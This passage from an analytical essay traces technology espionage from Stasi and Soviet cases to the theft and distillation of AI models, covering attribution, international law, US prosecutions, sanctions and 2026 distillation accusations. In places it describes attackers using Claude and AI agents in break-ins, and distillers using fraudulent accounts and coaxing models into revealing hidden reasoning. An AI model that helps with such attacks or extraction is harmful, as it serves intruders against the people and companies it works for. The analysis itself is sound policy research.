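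The theft also seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson found that spying tended to reduce patent applications, which they used to measure research. They may have overstated the effect, because a company that builds on stolen designs has less to patent, even if its engineers work just as hard. But managers who could order a foreign design from the Stasi would plausibly spend less on inventing their own. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, which also worked on microchips, had a Stasi office on its premises. In November 1986 the company applied for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered several of them in 1988.

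The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded that the Stasi's technical spying ultimately failed because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success. Both conclusions fit the electronics industry, the Stasi's main target, where East Germany benefited from stealing but was still far behind. Their working paper put the industry's productivity gap at 416 percent in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 562 percent without the spying.

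### Jet engines

Xu Yanjun was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who collected foreign aviation technology. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), he and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign companies to give paid talks in China between 2013 and 2018. Xu used a false name and posed as an official of a provincial science association. Before each visit, he told local aviation experts which technology he wanted. The experts met the visitor and then assessed what they had learned. While the guests were at dinner, ministry officers hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

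Xu also recruited employees at a French engine maker's plant in China. In 2013 he had one of them plant malware on a visiting French colleague's laptop, hoping to reach the company's network in France.

Xu's best-documented target was GE Aviation's composite fan module, which no other company had managed to duplicate. In March 2017, one of Xu's contacts used LinkedIn to invite David Zheng, a GE engineer, to speak at a university in Nanjing. Before the trip, Zheng downloaded five of GE's internal, export-controlled training files to his own computer. He received $3,500 for his expenses and the talk. The FBI interviewed him that November, and he agreed to cooperate.

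With GE's help, the FBI had a two-page company document sent to Xu, who asked for more and wanted Zheng to bring his work computer to a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived in April 2018, carrying $7,000 in cash, blank memory cards and photographs of Zheng's family. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He served much less because President Joe Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange, according to *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies* (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024).

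The trial produced estimates of the harm Xu intended, but these are weak evidence of what China gained. GE put the cost of developing an engine at $107 million. The judge instead assumed a Chinese rival would take 1 percent of GE's business for one year, and estimated the harm at about $50 million.

Whatever China obtained, it still does not have its own engine in service on a large airliner. Its C919 began carrying passengers in 2023 and flies on the LEAP-1C, made by a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran, both of which Xu had targeted. In 2025 the United States temporarily stopped exports of that engine, which gave China another reason to want its own. 于 (2026) reports in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* that the Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, may be certified in 2027 or 2028, at least fourteen years after Xu's campaign began. The engine has to pass tests with ice, swallowed water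 and bird strikes. China must then test it on the C919 and certify the aircraft again. Stolen drawings can help engineers design an engine that passes these tests, but the engineers still have to build and test it.

Outsiders don't know how much stolen information went into the CJ-1000A, so they can't tell how much time theft saved. But several years of spying on the leading companies was not enough to match them quickly.

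### Know-how that isn't in the files

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to make fighter jets that could rival America's, even though it could spy over computer networks.

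This is partly because engineers know a great deal that they have never written down. A cook can follow a good soufflé recipe and still have the soufflé collapse, because the recipe doesn't describe how the egg whites should look. The Gillis add in War on the Rocks that tiny imperfections can make a whole aircraft fail or leave it open to enemy countermeasures. Finding and fixing them takes years of testing, and someone who has only the final drawings has to repeat much of that work.

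This contradicts an older view, the "advantage of backwardness," that lagging countries can catch up cheaply by using the leaders' research. The article led to an exchange with Horowitz and Pasandideh in the same journal, published as *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019).

Imitation probably does save something. The Soviet radar designers reported large savings, and East German industry became measurably more productive. These cases are old, though, and technology has become more complex since. The East German results also fit part of the Gillis' argument. Industries close to the West German level gained most, presumably because their engineers already knew enough to use what they received.

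A spy can also try to obtain the unwritten knowledge by recruiting people who have it. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) notes that China belongs to the supply chains and university networks that produce new technology, while the Soviet Union was largely shut out. Xu's invitations made use of these connections. An engineer who gives a talk and answers questions can explain what the drawings leave out.

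A state can gain from stolen technology without matching the leader. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission in 2014, credited heavy investment and "a healthy dose of espionage" with making Chinese weapons good enough for many buyers at a lower price.

### Weights and methods compared with blueprints

The Gillis' argument applies poorly to model weights, at least at first. A blueprint describes an engine that the thief still has to build, whereas weights are the finished product. They contain the results of what the company's engineers knew but never wrote down. They are also easy to multiply, like the silkworm eggs.

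The bomb is a better comparison in one respect, because a state with stolen weights and no chips is much like the Soviet Union with Fuchs's sketch and no plutonium. But a state that already has large data centers and experienced engineers can start using the model almost immediately, which no earlier technology thief could do with a weapon or an engine.

The advantage wears off quickly, however. If a country's best laboratory is nine months behind the leader, stealing the leader's newest model gives it what it would have built nine months later. By then the stolen copy is worth little, unless the laboratory has used it to speed up its own work. A country five years behind would keep the advantage for longer, but it is also the least likely to have the chips. An engine design can stay useful for decades, whereas a state that depends on stolen weights has to keep stealing new ones. One well-placed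 defector could cut off the supply, as Vetrov did for Line X in Europe.

The older cases are a better guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets than to the theft of weights. Algorithmic secrets outlast any one model but, like engine designs, need skilled people to use them. If the East German pattern holds, countries with strong laboratories would gain most from stealing them, and a few good secrets would matter more than thousands of ordinary documents. Some of the most useful secrets reveal which approach works. The Defense Department estimated that stolen technology redirected about a hundred Soviet military projects a year. Fuchs showed the Soviets which approach worked for the atomic bomb, but his hydrogen bomb information included ideas that turned out to be wrong. A company's private notes could mislead a thief in the same way, since they also describe ideas that will fail.

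It is less clear that stealing methods would crowd out a country's own AI research. East Germany's state-owned firms had little competition at home. A private AI laboratory with several domestic rivals would take a bigger risk if it stopped doing research and relied on stolen methods.

### Did legal doubt affect the decisions?

There seems to be no known record of anyone in Moscow asking whether international law allowed the atomic spying. The same is true of East Germany. In a policy document, Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, set the purely practical goal of acquiring Western technical information "in steadily increasing volume."

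The Line X case involves more law, but that law was American. In the 1970s, leading Soviet computer scientists got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which left the Defense Department no time to object. Weiss writes that this was legal, because Line X had studied the regulations and used them to its advantage. When lawful routes failed, the Soviets turned to theft. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes a Soviet state committee that asked the intelligence services for technology it could not get "by open or legal means."

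Clearer rules on exports did not stop the stealing and may have encouraged it. In 1974 President Richard Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful computers to communist countries. Weiss notes that the Soviets then had to design their own, while Line X stole what they lacked. East Germany also relied more on spying as the Western embargo tightened. But these rules limited trade, and a clear rule against spying might work differently.

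Xu took many precautions, such as using false names and suggesting a meeting in a coffee shop where GE employees wouldn't see Zheng. Someone also remotely wiped one of the phones the police seized. These actions are consistent with fear of arrest and aren't evidence of his government's view of international law. His campaign began before the 2015 commitment on commercial hacking and continued after it. The appeal court had no reason to discuss whether China had broken international law, because Xu was on trial for crimes under American law.

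In each case, the silence could mean that nobody asked about the law, that officials asked and decided it allowed the spying, or that the legal advice is still secret. The cases also all come from operations that went ahead. If a government's lawyers ever talked it out of stealing something, there would be no stolen documents for a defector to reveal and no spy for a court to try.

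## What can a victim state do to a state that is caught?

A government that wants to punish another state for stealing model weights must first establish who took them, a process called attribution. Investigators identify the people who broke in, and lawyers then ask whether those people acted for a state. After that, the government's options depend on whether the theft broke international law and whether it can reach anything the thief values, such as an agent, a bank account or a supply of American machines.

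### Attribution

Investigators usually have to combine several clues to identify an intruder. They compare the intruder's tools with those from earlier break-ins, trace the servers the intruder used, and look for habits such as working hours, coding style and mistakes in English. All of these clues can mislead, because hackers buy tools from one another and can imitate someone else's habits. An intelligence service may know who was responsible from a source inside the other government, but it usually won't expose the source to prove its case. International law does not require the victim state to publish its evidence.

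A state is legally responsible for a theft by its army officers or intelligence staff, even when they exceed their orders. Responsibility is harder to establish when the thieves are contractors. The usual test is Article 8 of the rules on state responsibility completed in 2001 by a UN body of lawyers and reprinted in *International Law Commission Report*, a Red Cross casebook page. Under Article 8, a group's acts count as the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

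The international lawyer Kubo Mačák argues that instruction, direction and control are three separate standards, so meeting any one is enough to make a state responsible. A ministry that tells a contractor to copy a particular company's weights has given an instruction. Control is harder to show. The United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The ICJ still did not hold it responsible for their violations of the laws of war, because it had not effectively controlled the operations in which they were committed. A state that only buys stolen weights from freelance hackers probably isn't responsible for the break-in.

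*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a typical contractor, a group the FBI calls QTFY, which worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. The group's targets included NASA and the US Senate, and the Justice Department seized its web domains in August 2026. The client list makes it likely that the Chinese government was behind much of the hacking, but it doesn't show that a ministry ordered any particular break-in. A government needs to prove such an order if it accuses China itself of a breach, but American prosecutors can charge the hackers without that proof.

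AI-run operations may make it technically harder to identify the attacker. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, argues that investigators rely on human habits that AI replaces with standardized, automated steps, so that a state, a proxy and a criminal gang look much alike. In July 2026, according to Lee, a tool running up to eight AI agents broke into at least 85 Taiwanese government accounts over four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that described the attack, couldn't tell which model the agents used.

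A company that rents out its model can catch hackers who use it. In 2025, Anthropic found that hackers it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude model against about 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught them only because they worked on its own platform, where its staff look for abuse. According to Just Security, the model made thousands of requests at the campaign's peak, often several in a second. Hackers who run a model on their own servers leave no such record with its maker. A state could run a stolen frontier model the same way, so a first theft might make later ones harder to trace.

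AI agents change the legal test for responsibility less, because an agent is a tool, and an intelligence service that launches one is as responsible for it as for a computer virus. A service that replaces its contractors with agents can also no longer claim that the contractors acted on their own.

### What a breach of international law allows

If the theft broke international law, the victim may take countermeasures, breaking one of its own obligations to the thief in response. The International Law Commission, the UN body behind Article 8, also set out the conditions in *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*:

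- The aim must be to make the other state stop or repair its breach, not to punish it.
- The victim must first ask the other state to comply, and normally has to give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury, and reversible as far as possible.
- It may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with protected diplomats and embassies.
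- It must end once the other state has complied.

A victim that attributes the theft to the wrong state has no such excuse and is itself in breach.

These conditions are hard to apply to stolen weights. The thief can't give back exclusive possession. It could delete its copies, but a state that denies having them is unlikely to announce that it has deleted them, and the victim couldn't check. The thief could pay compensation, but it would have to admit the theft first. The victim might suspend an aviation agreement, for example, and never find out whether the thief had done enough for the agreement to resume.

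Breaking into the thief's servers to delete the weights is a more direct response. A government that accepts the strict access rule would have to justify this as a countermeasure. But the United Kingdom, which denies that hacking breaches sovereignty, could argue that its own intrusion needed no such justification, provided it coerced nobody. The British position therefore limits Britain's options less than Kurosaki suggests. Britain mainly gives up the right to suspend treaties and other commitments in response to the theft.

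A breach also gives allies a common legal complaint. Kurosaki considers this necessary for any collective response beyond retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts). It may not be enough, however, because governments disagree about whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures on another's behalf. The International Law Commission left the question open. In 2019, Estonia's president argued that allies may take such countermeasures in response to cyberattacks, while France's defense ministry wrote that they may not.

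Even if the theft broke no international rule, the victim can respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts. In April 2021, the United States responded to the SolarWinds break-in and other Russian activities by expelling ten Russian diplomats and imposing sanctions, including on six Russian technology companies. Russia expelled ten Americans in return. A state may expel diplomats without giving a reason, so the expulsions did not require a finding that the spying was unlawful. Kurosaki also mentions the plea of necessity, which excuses a state that breaks a rule to escape a grave and imminent peril. The plea is narrow and disputed, and it would rarely cover a response to a theft that is already over.

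The legal classification probably matters less to the United States than to a smaller victim. It can cut off chips, dollars and access to its market, mostly under its own laws. A country with little it can lawfully withhold would have more use for countermeasures.

### Charging people who will never appear

The main American criminal law against stealing trade secrets is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It creates two offenses, which differ mainly in who the thief means to help:

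- **Section 1832, theft of trade secrets.** Prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer. The maximum is ten years in prison for each count.
- **Section 1831, economic espionage.** Prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. The benefit need not be economic. The maximum is 15 years and a $5 million fine for each count.

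The Act covers conduct abroad if the offender is an American, or if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States. It would very likely cover a hacker in Shanghai who copies weights from a server in California. The Act exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government agencies, so it would not stop the CIA from copying a foreign company's weights.

In May 2014, a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army under both sections and computer crime laws. The 31 counts concerned five companies and a steelworkers' union. According to the indictment, one officer stole Westinghouse's designs for the pipes in a nuclear power plant while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. These were the first American charges against state hackers for stealing from companies.

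None of the five officers has stood trial, since China does not extradite its citizens to the United States. China protested the indictment by withdrawing from a joint working group on cyber issues. The indictment made the officers' names public and left them unable to travel safely to any country that might extradite them. That matters for spies who work abroad, such as Xu Yanjun, who was arrested in Belgium, but a hacker can work without leaving his country.

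The company could also sue. Since 2016, American law has let the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court over its theft, but foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. The main exceptions cover commercial activity and certain injuries inside the United States. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Ethiopia by an American in Maryland who alleged that its government had infected his computer with spyware. The court held that the injury exception requires the whole wrong to take place in the United States, and the Ethiopian operation had begun abroad. A suit over weights stolen by remote hacking would probably fail for the same reason. A company might have a better case if the state had used an agent in the United States or later sold the model.

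Private firms that receive the weights have no such immunity. But lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or beneficiaries are overseas, according to *What Every Multinational Should Know About*, a note on intellectual property sanctions by the law firm Foley & Lardner. State-owned companies fall between states and private firms. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the statute on foreign states' immunity does not protect these companies from criminal prosecution, though it left open whether older, unwritten rules might.

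### The chip factory that lost its suppliers

Export controls can hurt a foreign company long before a court rules. In 2016, Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned chipmaker, hired the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC to develop memory chips. American prosecutors later alleged that engineers who had moved to UMC from the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American rival, brought Micron's designs with them.

In October 2018, the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List, which bars companies from sending American goods, software or technology to a listed firm without a license. The department said Jinhua's chips threatened the survival of American companies that supplied the military. This justification did not require it to prove a theft. The Justice Department announced charges against Jinhua and UMC a few days later.

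Jinhua's new factory depended on a few American companies for its machines and for the engineers to install and maintain them. The engineers left within days, UMC stopped work on the project, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. In 2020, UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine.

Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reports that Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the case without a jury, acquitted Jinhua of conspiracy and economic espionage in February 2024. Her one-page order did not discuss her reasons. By then the company had been on the Entity List for more than five years, and the acquittal did not remove it.

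The export controls on Jinhua worked because it needed a steady supply of American machines and expertise. A state that has stolen weights also needs hardware, but the United States already restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, so it has less left to threaten if China steals weights. The threat would be stronger against a state that still depended on American chips.

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer working on AI data centers. Beginning in May 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described the chips, networks and software that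 Google uses to train large models, so they were closer to algorithmic secrets than to weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* announced an expanded case in 2025, with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, one of each for every category of secrets.

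Ding argued that he could not be guilty of economic espionage because no government had sponsored the theft and he had never passed on the files. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both points, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Section 1831 requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and the benefit may be reputational, strategic or tactical. But the judge said the benefit must go to the Chinese government, not merely to China as a country or to Ding. He let the charges proceed because an internal memo showed Ding's company marketing its services to public universities and city governments.

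In January 2026 a jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The judge was not satisfied, because prosecutors had presented the theft as complete by the spring of 2023, once Ding had uploaded the files, but their best evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. Prosecutors replied that he had planned to work with those bodies all along. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own laptop, but the judge said they had not presented that download to the jury as the theft.

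On August 20, the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions and kept the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Both sides are appealing.

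Courts can give much longer sentences for theft alone. The Justice Department reports that another engineer, Chenguang Gong, got 46 months after pleading guilty to one count, though his files concerned missile detection and other military technology. Prosecutors can also prove a charge under section 1831. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

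A professional intelligence service could exploit this requirement. An officer posing as a private investor could recruit an AI engineer who believed he was helping a startup. The engineer would be guilty of theft under section 1832, but he would not have intended or known that a government would benefit.

### Sanctions without a trial

The American government could punish companies linked to Ding without winning the espionage charges against him. On October 19, 2026, it sanctioned Zhisuan and the startup incubator MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, along with three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must have occurred on or after January 5, 2023, and must threaten the security,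 economy or financial stability of the United States. Officials do not have to persuade a jury or show that a foreign government benefited.

The Treasury notice *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (OFAC, 2026) blocks the investment funds' property under American jurisdiction and prohibits all transactions with them except importing goods. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures," according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

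The government had first used this law eight months earlier, to sanction a Russian broker. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) explains that an employee of an American defense contractor had stolen eight secret techniques for breaking into software, which then reached the broker, whose advertised customers include the Russian government. A similar broker in stolen weights would be an obvious target for the same law.

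### Do the penalties deter states?

The penalties probably deter some individuals and companies, since an engineer in California can go to prison and an investor can lose American partners. A government that uses a hacker risks less, because the hacker stays in his own country and the government can keep the weights even after a conviction. It may also get its agents back, as China did with Xu in a prisoner exchange.

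The best evidence that penalties influence a state is the fall in Chinese hacking after the 2014 indictment, though Xi's military reforms explain it about as well. But according to Lee, QTFY operated from May 2018 to June 2026, and so continued after the APT10 charges of December 2018 and Xu's conviction in 2021. A Lawfare columnist compared the American response to distillation with the "ineffective measures" the United States had used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

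The penalties didn't stop the hacking, but there might have been more without them, so continued hacking doesn't show that they had no effect.

Exposure also used to disrupt a group's hacking, because defenders could block its tools once someone had published them. It may now be less disruptive. Lawfare describes a hacking group called SilkParasite that uses AI to write many families of malware, so losing one sets it back less. The American government has also tried to embarrass hackers in their own countries. When it sanctioned Iranian hackers in 2026, it pointed out that they were breaking into Iranian companies too.

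The penalties may influence what a state does with stolen weights more than whether it steals them. If the state gives the model to a company that sells abroad, the United States can sanction the company, cut off its suppliers and seize its American assets. But if an intelligence service runs the model on chips it already owns, there is no company to sanction or supplier to cut off.

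## Is copying a model through its public interface espionage?

In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. The companies had allegedly collected answers from American models through the ordinary paid service. Espionage law fits this poorly because it concerns what states do in secret. Distillation is still relevant to weight theft, because a country whose companies can get much of what they want this way has less reason to steal weights.

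### From answers to a new model

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. They keep only the teacher's good answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

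*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that developers use the teacher model to answer questions, write out its reasoning, remove errors from their training data and grade the student model's attempts. Grading is useful because training by trial and error depends on identifying which attempts worked. Sums are easy to check, but it takes a strong model to judge whether a large program still works after someone has rewritten it in another programming language.

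Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, so customers there go through resellers, which pass their questions to the model through many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed questions meant to copy the model with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

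The student model learns mainly what the questions cover, whereas someone who steals the weights gets all of the original model's abilities. The distiller also needs a decent model to start from, and the chips and engineers to train it. It can copy only models that a company sells, not those the company keeps for its own staff.

Distillation has some advantages over theft. The developer gets a model it built and understands, and it can repeat the process whenever the American company releases a better one. The new model doesn't necessarily inherit the original's safeguards. CNAS adds that once one Chinese company has published an improved model, others can distill from it instead of from the American one.

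### Accusations and replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced them partly through account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees were getting around its access restrictions, and Google had reported similar attempts on its Gemini models without naming anyone. None of the three Chinese companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's allegations.

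The American government took up the complaint that spring. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that a White House memorandum of April 23 blamed entities based mainly in China for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns." The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments, and it sent Beijing a formal message. At talks in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne, American officials told Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

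The strongest accusations came in an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of how these companies develop models, and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

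It seems well established that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it helped them. According to CNAS, measuring this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not bother with distillation if it didn't help. That is reasonable, but it shows only that distillation helps, not that these companies depend on it. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, data and model design.

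The published volumes are also less informative than they seem. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, and writes that even a third of that would be orders of magnitude more than the estimated 6.4 billion tokens in one of the datasets behind DeepSeek's R1 model. A third would in fact be about 8 to 21 times as much, and the three companies did not take equal shares. DeepSeek had under 1 percent of the exchanges. Assuming the same number of tokens per exchange, that is roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax's campaign looks large enough to matter a good deal, but the use of Claude that Anthropic observed from DeepSeek does not. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies.

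The advisory names particular models and companies but discloses little of its evidence, and some of its dates can't be right. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025.

China rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "self-reliance," according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that Mao did not address any of the specific allegations and that no company was known to have done so either.

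Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, had answered a similar charge in July. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The administration claimed that Moonshot had used the results in Kimi K3. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Xia replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record.

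The dates rule out a model built on Fable from the start, but not a last round of training on Fable's answers. Anthropic had seen MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But the accusers had published little proof, as researchers complained to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

American AI companies also distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for doing so. Critics also find the complaint hypocritical because American companies trained their models on other people's work without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts, but it may make other governments less sympathetic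 to the complaint.

### Which law did the distillers break?

Someone paid for most of these answers, so the simplest legal claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic's regional limits exclude Chinese companies. But a company that buys through a reseller may never have accepted those terms, and American court judgments are hard to enforce in China.

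A trade-secret claim is weaker against distillation than against theft of the weights. The AI company sells its model's answers to anyone, so a single answer is hardly a secret. The weights and training methods are secret, but the distiller never obtains them. American law also lets people study a product they have lawfully bought to learn how it works.

The company could reply that the distillers lied to get access, and that a huge collection of answers deserves protection even if one answer doesn't. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2020. It held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be theft of the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But the quotes reproduced part of that database, whereas a model's answers don't reproduce any of its weights.

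The claim looks stronger for the model's step-by-step reasoning. Many American companies hide this reasoning from customers, so a distiller who manipulates the model into outputting it has taken something the company tried to keep secret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* treats the whole question as unsettled.

According to Just Security, the federal law against unauthorized access to computers may fit better, because the distillers used false credentials to get past a block. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, holding that people who are allowed into a system don't violate it merely by using what they find there for a forbidden purpose. Prosecutors would therefore have to focus on how a distiller got in rather than what it did with the answers. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), an American think tank, concludes that existing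 laws are probably not enough against large state-backed campaigns.

None of this makes China responsible under international law. Article 8 requires instruction, direction or control, and the American agencies claimed only that the government probably knew. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation in general in its documents, for example in a January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing, but that these documents contain no instructions to distill American models. Encouraging a lawful technique is very different from ordering companies to open false accounts.

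Knowledge matters more under the *Corfu Channel* judgment, in which the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The United States could argue that China knew about the copying and did nothing. But governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks, and a company that breaks another's terms of use doesn't obviously violate any right of the United States.

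If a Chinese ministry distilled a model itself, attribution would not be a problem, but it would still be hard to find a breach of sovereignty. Asking a model questions damages nothing, so it doesn't meet the effects threshold, and the United Kingdom doesn't recognize a separate rule against violating sovereignty. The African Union's ban on "any unauthorized access" might cover an account opened under a false name. But that reading would also cover a government press officer who pretends to be in another country to watch its television online, which few governments would call a violation of sovereignty.

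The 2015 promise by Obama and Xi doesn't clearly apply to distillation either. Distillation has an obvious commercial purpose, which would be harder to prove with stolen weights. But nobody has shown that the Chinese government conducted or knowingly supported it, and it may not count as theft of intellectual property. An intelligence service that secretly distilled a foreign company's model could fairly be accused of economic espionage, but a private company that did the same would be more like a dishonest customer.

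### Proposed penalties

Just Security proposes three steps. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its export blacklist, the Entity List. The president would then declare a national emergency, letting him bar American cloud companies from renting the three companies computers for training and sanction the resellers and individuals involved. If the distillation continued, he would freeze the three companies' assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. Each step would come with conditions for reversing it, because the aim is to change the companies' behavior. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it has before.

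CNAS would target the resellers first and threaten the AI companies doing the distilling with full sanctions only if they continued. It notes that the Commerce Department doesn't treat answering questions over the internet as an export, so the Entity List may not stop an American company from serving a listed one. Z.AI, for example, has been on the list since January 2025 for helping China's military, yet the advisory says that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. CNAS also wants the government to assure AI companies that they may warn one another about distillers without breaking antitrust law.

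The main bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to identify the distillers within 180 days and publish a list of them. It would permit, but not require, sanctions. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objects that its definition of the offense relies too heavily on terms of service, which AI companies write themselves.

A House committee approved the bill 43–0 in April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

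AI companies have moved faster with technical defenses. The advisory also suggests that they subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers. The United States did something similar in the 1980s when it fed faulty chips to Soviet technology thieves. Honest customers could get worse answers if a company wrongly suspects them.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

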